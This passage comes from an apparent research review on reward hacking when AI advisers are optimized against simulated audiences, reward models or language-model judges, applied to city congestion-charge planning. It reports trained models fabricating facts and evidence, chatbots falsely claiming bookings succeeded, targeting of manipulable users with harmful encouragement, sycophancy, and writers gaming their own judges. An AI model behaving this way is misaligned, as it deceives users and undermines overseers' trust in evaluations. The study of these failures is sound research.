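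Rejection fine-tuning trains the writer on the version that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning the writer produced before it, and discards the losing version. Text feedback does the same but also trains the writer to predict what each persona thought of the two versions. For example, a persona might like the mention of battery life but dislike the hype around it, which a win or loss alone doesn't show.

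This is a weak search because each writer learned from the better of two drafts, in a single pass through the items, and was instructed to stay true to the source.

### Gains and harms

El and Zou tested the trained writers on 1,024 new items per task. A gain of 7.5 in the table means the trained writer won 57.5% of its contests against its untrained version. The other columns show the share of messages that a detector, OpenAI's GPT-4o, flagged before and after training.

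| Writer and method | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Election gain | Disinformation | Social media gain | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
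| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The detector also flagged populist language, which rose from 27% to 30% of Qwen's campaign statements, and encouragement of unsafe acts, which stayed below 2% of posts. Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's two social media writers, which invented fewer figures after training.

The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look neater than it is by pairing results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. When rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points, its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, or about one more in every 770 pitches. For elections,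 the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms.

Most of the relative increases also start from very low rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, but that is about five extra pitches in 1,024 and could easily be chance. Its social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 with text feedback, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in sales and elections were larger on average than with the first audience, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism were the only harms that rose for every writer.

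The second experiment also shows how noisy the rates are. An untrained writer never learns who its audience is, so it should invent figures equally often in both experiments. But untrained Qwen did so in 1.7% of posts in one and 2.7% in the other, and untrained Llama in 7.8% and 5.9%. After text feedback, all four social media writers ended between 4.8% and 5.7%. Perhaps the audience liked a certain amount of numerical detail, true or false, and Qwen rose toward that amount while Llama fell toward it, which would explain why Llama's disinformation decreased.

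### What the audience could not check

One trained writer described a watch case as silicone, though the product listing didn't mention the material. Another gave a death toll of 80 for a bombing where the news article said at least 78. The personas saw only the two competing messages, not the listing or the article, so an invented detail could earn as much approval as a true one.

The writers and the audience came from different developers, but this did not prevent the audience's mistake, which came from missing information. Any other reader without the listing would have made it too. The detector came from the same developer as the audience but still caught many of the inventions, because El and Zou gave it the source text. This suggests that a city should give the reviewer of a draft the bus timetables and traffic counts, whichever company built the reviewer.

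The detector could still miss some of the same problems that the audience misses. El and Zou report that human checks of its verdicts supported its accuracy, which makes a large hidden error less likely. But its criteria were narrow. It counted any number that was not in the source as "disinformation", even a correct figure from the writer's general knowledge, but did not count an invented quotation without numbers.

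El and Zou also tried GPT-4o-mini as both writer and audience. With rejection fine-tuning and the first audience, it gained 8.1 points in sales and 1.7 on social media, compared with 6.3 and 2.8 for Llama, so using the same model for both roles gave no consistent advantage. They report only win rates for this writer, so the test can't show whether using the same model made the messages more deceptive. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election version as unsafe.

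El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences may penalize fabrication, and that a simulated audience may favor text in its own style. They ran one test on people, comparing the sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated rate. But like the simulated audience, the participants saw only the two descriptions and never received the product, so they could not have penalized an invented material.

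A much larger study gives some reason to doubt that real people would penalize fabrication heavily. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model for persuasion raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. That doesn't show that the false claims caused the gain, but any penalty people imposed for them was too small to cancel it.

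### Users who are easy to please

A year before *Moloch's Bargain*, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found more extreme behavior when the chatbot and its simulated users were more alike. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same model. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

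In another task, which resembled therapy, some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans, such as returning to drugs, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to this manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions, encourage their plans, and behave normally with everyone else. An average score across all users would hardly show this, and standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly missed it.

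Williams and colleagues tried to filter out the harmful conversations before training, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy task, mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. No real users took part, which Williams and colleagues argue matters less than it seems because a small minority of manipulable users is enough to cause the problem.

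Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, 2026) asked what happens when a model cannot tell which users are easily pleased. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the reactions of simulated users, varying only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's community had already voted on these posts.

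For every 10 percentage points added to the share of users who wanted validation, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to tell a person at fault that they were not. With no such users, that rate stayed at about 34%. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it became more willing to approve of both. Asking it to be honest gave posters almost no protection, because undeserved approval rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who did not.

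When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it targeted people much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study had. It approved of at least 96% of the validation seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and became harsher on everyone else. An adviser that writes one leaflet for a whole city would probably promise a little too much to everybody. One that answers residents individually and knows something about each could tell the gullible ones what they want to hear.

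### Training that weakens the writer's own review

*Moloch's Bargain* tested only one strength of search. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how harm grows with optimization, because it followed a writer through 100 steps of training. The writers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, acted as prosecutors in cases from London's historical criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and the reward was how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction.

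The average shift in a stubborn juror grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B writer and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B writer, on a scale where the juror began at 0.1. Invented claims of evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. The writers also invented more in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues then showed the writers some of these invented claims and asked whether they were true of the case. Writers accepted more of the same false claims the further they had trained. So an adviser that learns from simulated approval may get worse at reviewing its own drafts as those drafts become more persuasive. This applies only to an adviser whose weights change in training, because generating a hundred drafts and keeping the most popular one doesn't change the adviser's judgment.

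Teaching the writer models to spot fabrications raised their accuracy to nearly 100%, but they used about as many deceptive and coercive tactics as before. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each such tactic cut the number by more than half, but persuasion then improved only 26% to 27% over the starting point, much less than without the penalty. The judge used to detect these tactics was also a Qwen model, so it may have missed some of the same problems as the writer.

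### Approval and welfare

Customers may feel good about a choice and regret it once they learn more about the product. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap. A chatbot helped customers choose among products whose features only the chatbot could see, and a simulated customer rated the conversation. Training the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation steadily raised satisfaction, while true utility fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to tell a customer who wanted an 8K television that a set had 8K when it did not.

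To fix this, Liang and colleagues simulated what happened after the purchase and showed it to the simulated customer before asking for a rating. They then tried both chatbots on 200 people. A person's utility was −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a product with the feature at a good price.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
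|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A city that asked only for immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots about equally good.

Liang and colleagues argue that the remedy works even when the chatbot's own model simulates the outcomes, because what the chatbot tells the customer can't change them. That argument covers how an adviser describes a policy but not which policy it chooses. The chatbot can't change the television's features, but an adviser chooses the congestion charge as well as the words describing it. If the simulation wrongly predicts that weekly dividends make everyone better off, simulated residents who see that outcome will approve of the dividend even more confidently.

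Approval from real people can have the same weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to defer to the AI, in which case approval would reflect their welfare better than the result suggests.

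*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a smaller experiment, found that people gave lower marks for respect and satisfaction to the 2026 study's most objective assistant, the one that best resisted pressure to change a correct answer. The quality of people's final writing did not differ significantly between assistants, so the ratings didn't reflect how well people did.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and that this probably contributed, along with other changes. The company's tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway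 and began withdrawing it three days later. A city that piloted a charge and measured only whether people liked it could make the same mistake with real residents.

A council can hardly keep a charge that voters reject, so cities have to consider approval, but they can make it harder to win through wording alone. Someone other than the adviser could write the summary that simulated residents read, in a fixed format that covers the fee, the exemptions and who pays more. A reviewer could check each factual claim against the city's own data. The adviser would then have to change the charge itself to raise its score, though it could still choose changes that sound better than they are.

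## Reward models under stronger search and with shared pretraining

Researchers can plot how true quality changes with search strength for reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs, but nobody can do this for a city's true welfare. A reward model stands in for human approval, as a simulated population does, and a developer can search against it as hard as the computing budget allows. Older reward models only produce a number, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies a newer kind that writes out a verdict and sometimes its reasons, much like a simulated resident.

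### A large model in place of the public

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to rate outputs at every stage of a search would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a separate language model's answers to users' requests against a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model. In the city's case, the gold model stands for the real residents, the proxy for the simulated ones and the answering model for the adviser.

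One of the requests was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small proxy picked the best of ten answers, it chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. From a hundred answers it chose one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. From 30,000 it chose one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Scores on single questions vary irregularly like this, and a clean pattern appears only in the average over many questions. The gold model's higher score for the pothole also shows that its ratings can differ from a person's judgment.

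### Converting best-of-n into a distance

Gao and colleagues searched in two ways, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and measured both by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. For best-of-n, a formula gives this divergence without any measurement. Line up everything the model might write from the lowest-scoring to the highest, and let u be the share of outputs that score below a particular one. Picking the best of n makes that output n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that win. The average of log u for a winner is −1/n, so

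KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For n = 100 it is 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, so a typical winner is about 37 times as likely under best-of-100 as under the original model. If several outputs tie for the top score, the true divergence is smaller.

### The rise, the peak and the fall

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start of the search, these curves fitted the results:

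- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Early in a best-of-n search, d is small and the term with b hardly matters, so the gold score rises by about a for each unit of distance. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The proxy's own score keeps climbing throughout. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score falls more slowly after its peak, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

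The table applies the best-of-n curve to an imaginary proxy whose gold score peaks at n = 100.

| Candidates tried | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 56% |
| 5.2 million | 14.5 | 3.80 | 0% |

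The first few candidates bring most of the benefit, and it takes a very long search to lose it all. This decline is much more gradual than in the worked model's blind-spot example, where the score dropped sharply once the sample was likely to include a harmful draft. But an average over many questions may hide sharp drops on some of them, as the riddle suggests.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they extended the search to 60,000, so its success over the larger range counts as a prediction. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, since independent bell-curve errors alone would never reverse the rise, as in the worked model.

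### What moves the peak

Larger reward models have a smaller b, so the gold score peaks later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit reward models of every size with the same a and let only b change.

More human data also helps, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. A city therefore can't make up for a lack of human answers by reusing the few it has.

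Using a larger model to write the answers didn't make overoptimization worse. The model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This suggests that a city with a more powerful adviser might not face worse overoptimization, but the test covered only two model sizes, both far weaker than current models.

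In these experiments, penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given KL divergence but did not raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Another remedy is to stop partway, collect fresh human ratings, train a new reward model and continue. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a reinforcement-learning search of length d into k stages adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Four stages add twice as much as two. This formula is calculated from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. By the same calculation, fresh ratings do not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

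### How much search the human data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence that the search is allowed and M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

More search helps while K is smaller than log M. Once K exceeds log M, the data is the limit, and further search adds nothing the data can support and may do damage.

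They prove this for a simplified case in which the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. They then repeated Gao's experiment at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Meta's Llama and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters based on Alibaba's Qwen3. The number of comparisons ran from 600 to 300,000, and the search picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. Without noise in the labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. It explained about 95% to 96% when they flipped a third of the labels to imitate inconsistent raters.

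The data only weakly constrain the exact curve. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as its square root. For a planner, the important finding is that both grow slowly. Raising the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, increases the square root of log M by only 40%.

The theory also gives a rough idea of how many drafts are worth trying. Since K for best-of-n is about log n − 1, a limit on K is also a limit on n. The proofs place the limit on n somewhere between the square root of the number of comparisons and the number itself, up to constants. If a city had 10,000 comparisons, all about congestion charges, the limit would be between roughly 100 and 10,000 drafts. Comparisons about other subjects count for less, because Aouad and colleagues multiply M by the fraction of possible answers relevant to the question. For a new kind of charge, that fraction may be close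 to zero.

Aouad and colleagues found each peak by choosing the best n after seeing the gold scores. A city has no gold scores, so even if the law is exactly right, it describes the gain available to someone who already knows when to stop.

### Twenty-five reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Gao's experiment varied the search, but the gold model, the proxies and the writer all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) varied both the search and the pretraining a little.

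Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of web text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and writing summaries that stay true to the source.

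The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they agreed with human preferences about Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when used to select summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of n summaries, then had the other reward models score its choice. The table gives the average gain over an unselected summary for the largest models. The last column is calculated from their figures.

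| Candidates tried | Scored by the selector | By models from the same pretraining run | By models from other runs | Share of the gap that same-run models reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 43% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 44% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 47% |

When choosing among 64 candidates, the selector rated its choice 0.53 higher than models from a different pretraining run did. A model that shared the selector's pretraining rated it only 0.25 lower than the selector did, so a city using such a model as a reviewer would have found less than half of the overstatement.

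In the worked model, the overstatement grows with search but the fraction of it that a related reviewer reveals stays the same. These results fit that well. Between 2 and 64 candidates, the gap more than tripled while the revealed share rose by only four points. The share ranged from 27% for the smallest models on Reddit summaries to 59% for the largest on helpful replies, but within each setting it changed by less than five points as the search grew. The true shares are probably lower, because models from other runs also make some of the same errors as the selector.

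The combined effect of stronger search and shared pretraining is clearer in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models alone or in ensembles of five, averaging the members' scores. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining run, while members of a pretraining ensemble come from different runs. The table gives a larger T5 reward model's scores for the quality of helpful replies when the smallest reward models supplied the reward. A lower KL penalty means a stronger search.

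| KL penalty | One reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward made almost no difference under weak search. Under the strongest search, the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble lost nearly all their gains from moderate search, while the pretraining ensemble kept most of its gains. A developer who tested only at a penalty of 0.1, where search is weak, would have concluded that separate pretraining runs were not worth the money.

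With the largest reward models, all three arrangements stayed above 2.2 on helpful replies at the weakest penalty tried. Best-of-n also produced smaller differences. When the largest models picked from 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, another Google model that had not been trained on that data, to compare the outputs. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more deterioration under reinforcement learning. Shared human ratings can evidently hide errors in the same way as shared pretraining.

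### Errors that every model shared

Some failures persisted even with the pretraining ensembles. The share of helpful replies written as lists rose to about half, although lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and vague, with fewer numbers.

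The preference data partly explains this. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference far beyond the lengths people had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree on close calls between familiar outputs, which is a useful sign of uncertainty, but can all agree with high confidence on unfamiliar ones. A long policy search would often end up among unfamiliar drafts.

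The five runs used different random seeds but the same architecture, web corpus and human preferences, so the study covers only a small step from a single model toward models with no common origin. It is striking that changing the random seed matters at all. Models from different companies still might not catch the lists, because a preference for lists could come from the human ratings or from web text that every company uses.

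### Leanings that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models with different base models, a larger difference than the random seed. They had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier experiment, one developer had trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same human preferences, and the Llama model's top answer was "Freedom" while the Gemma model's was "Love".

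To check that the base model was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on different base models with identical data and settings. The difference between them narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It took around 100,000 comparisons to substantially reduce the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, and both still differed from those built on Qwen.

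Policies are very different from single words, but a congestion charge can appear as a restriction on drivers' freedom or as a favor to the neighborhood, and simulated residents built on Llama might weigh these differently from residents built on Gemma. If they did, comparing the two groups would show that at least one is inaccurate, as in Chicago.

Lineage can also link the writer to the scorer, and this link matters most for an adviser. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, reports that reward models rank text from their own base model, or from close relatives of it, slightly higher than other reward models do. The pattern held when the reward models were separated by training data. If simulated residents gave every draft from a related adviser the same small bonus, the bonus wouldn't change which of the adviser's drafts won, but it would put a planner's own draft at a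 disadvantage. If the bonus varied, a search would gradually select the drafts that sounded most like the residents' own model.

### What averaging several reward models can remove

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect ensembles to help. Averaging several reward models brings the proxy closer to the true reward on the original model's outputs, and the closer the proxy is, the more of the gain from optimizing it is real.

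Averaging removes only the errors that differ, however. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much that leaves. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as this number of independent evaluators:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With the worked model's correlation of 0.8, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.25. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

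They also show that the largest overstatement to expect from a search grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, if extreme errors are rare enough. The two results together determine how much extra search an ensemble can offset. If a city replaces a single evaluator with an ensemble worth 1.5 evaluators and searches 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the limit on overstatement stays the same.

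As in the worked model, disagreement between evaluators can't reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. Suppose the true quality of each draft were higher by some amount, which can vary between drafts, and every evaluator's error on that draft were lower by the same amount. All the scores would be the same, so no analysis of the scores alone could distinguish the two cases.

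On real data the benefit was modest. Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions, and had five evaluators pick the best. About 37% of the test questions had a correct answer among the 32. Using the average of the five evaluators, they picked a correct answer for 10% of the questions, about 3 percentage points more than with a single evaluator on average. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so stronger models might give different results.

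*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the common ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the choice mattered little, and in Afrin and Shihab's audit no rule reliably picked better answers than the plain average. Both results would be expected if most of the remaining error is common to every member of the ensemble.

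Pretraining a model five times is expensive, which pushes developers toward ensembles of closely related reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, such as a single base model with several small scoring layers on top. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten such layers on a frozen version of Gemma, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The ten layers gave different scores after training on the same data, but they all relied on the same frozen model's representation of each text, so anything that model represented badly would probably cause errors in all ten.

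Combining models from different families doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged verdicts from four developers' models, and the reward still rose while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 gave the right answer.

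### From reward models to policies

The shape of the curve probably carries over to a policy search, at least as a warning. An adviser's first few dozen drafts should bring real improvement, but later drafts may raise the simulated score while lowering true welfare. This fall is not inevitable. As Wahi recounts in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. A city can't tell from the simulated score alone which pattern it is in.

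Ordinary accuracy tests did not show which reward models were easy to exploit, and they probably will not show this for simulated populations either. Eisenstein's 25 reward models would all have passed the same validation study, so a simulated population could match a past survey as well as others do and still be much easier to exploit.

The fact that results on a riddle peak at a hundred answers doesn't show how many congestion charges a city can safely try. Reward models also learn from thousands of human choices between outputs of the kind they will score. Simulated residents usually lack this advantage, and few cities have collected that many choices between possible congestion charges.

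KL divergence is hard to use as a safety limit for a policy adviser. It has a simple formula for best-of-n, but that formula doesn't cover an adviser that revises drafts in response to complaints. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Wahi adds that limiting the size of a text edit doesn't limit its effect. In one case Wahi reports, a small change to a prompt's wording copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

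The gold models weaken the evidence because Gao's proxies could share errors with the gold model that real people would not make, and the gold model would score those errors as quality. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. They also did not expect their writer models to manipulate a proxy deliberately, because the models of 2022 were too weak, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. An adviser in late 2026 could work out how simulated residents react and deliberately write for them.

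None of these experiments varied both the strength of the search and the relationship between the writer and the scorer. Eisenstein's ensembles differed in how closely their scorers were related to one another, which is more relevant to the city's choice of reviewer than to its choice of adviser.

A city could draw its own rough curve. From a single batch of 1,000 drafts, it could take the first draft and the simulated residents' favorites among the first 10, the first 100, and all 1,000. A panel of real residents could then rate the four in random order, without seeing the simulated scores. One batch would give a noisy result, so the city would need to repeat the exercise on several policy questions. Opinions could still shift after adoption, as they did in Stockholm.

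## Language-model judges whose errors spread to the models they train

Developers who lack the human preference data to train a reward model often ask an ordinary language model to score each output, or to accept or reject it. Simulated residents judge draft policies in much the same way. The judge and the writer are often the same model.

### One model as editor and grader

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both grader and editor of 23 college application essays by real applicants. In each of five rounds, the grader scored the essay out of ten and suggested changes, and the editor rewrote it. Human graders with a background in the humanities then scored the essays against the same criteria, and none of them saw two versions from the same sequence of rewrites.

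GPT-3.5's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. The two sets of marks agreed throughout only on grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human marks stopped rising after one edit or dropped towards the end.

The researchers also varied whether the editor and the grader could see one earlier version or three. GPT-3.5's marks diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same amount of history, and the gap was wider with three versions than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which graded each essay with no history, stayed close to the human marks. So using one model for both jobs did not produce the gap by itself. A city could take the same precaution for almost nothing by having a fresh copy of the model, with no record of the earlier drafts, score the final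 one.

GPT-4 also scored its own edits too generously, but less so, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. But the search lasted only five rounds, and Pan and colleagues never paired an editor with a grader built on a different model. In later experiments that trained the writer on the judge's verdicts, fresh judges were much less reliable.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and judge them without an answer key. Zhou trained the model towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected, and ran this cycle twice. Zhou then graded the model's answers to 1,319 new problems against a key the model never saw.

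The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded the same model for matching the answer key, its verdicts did not inflate and its accuracy rose by three points, so the judging caused the inflation, not the training method.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a short format without reasoning first, to leave room for errors. That choice matters because of a simple bound. If a is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

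judge's pass rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × m ≤ 1 − a

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, because it cannot accept more than all of them. At 20% accuracy the limit is about 80 points, and the measured gap was 74. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points. A flawed judge therefore has little room to overstate the quality of an adviser's drafts for ordinary bus fares, most of which would work tolerably well, but a lot of room when the adviser drafts kinds of charge that nobody has tried.

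Zhou also showed the model's wrong answers to other judges, none of which had taken part in the training.

| Judge | Relation to the trained model | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same family, larger | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Different developer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Different developer | 76% | 92% |
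| Three families, all must accept | Mixed | 44% | 55% |

Every judge got worse. Meta's Llama worsened the least, which may be a sign that a different lineage helps, but Google's Gemma went from accepting three quarters of the wrong answers to accepting nearly all of them. The panel figures come from the panel's best run. Over three runs, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average.

Training with the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and acceptance by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. A model that learns to satisfy several judges at once seems to learn something that satisfies judges in general.

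The effect does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, the verdicts inflated in three of five runs and did not change in the other two.

Searching for the output a judge rates highest causes similar errors without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one it judged best for each. With a single program per problem, the pass rate it estimated was 20 points above the true rate. With the best of 16, its estimate was 59 points above, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. With an 8B judge from the same family, the final gap was 38 points.

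### What a larger panel adds

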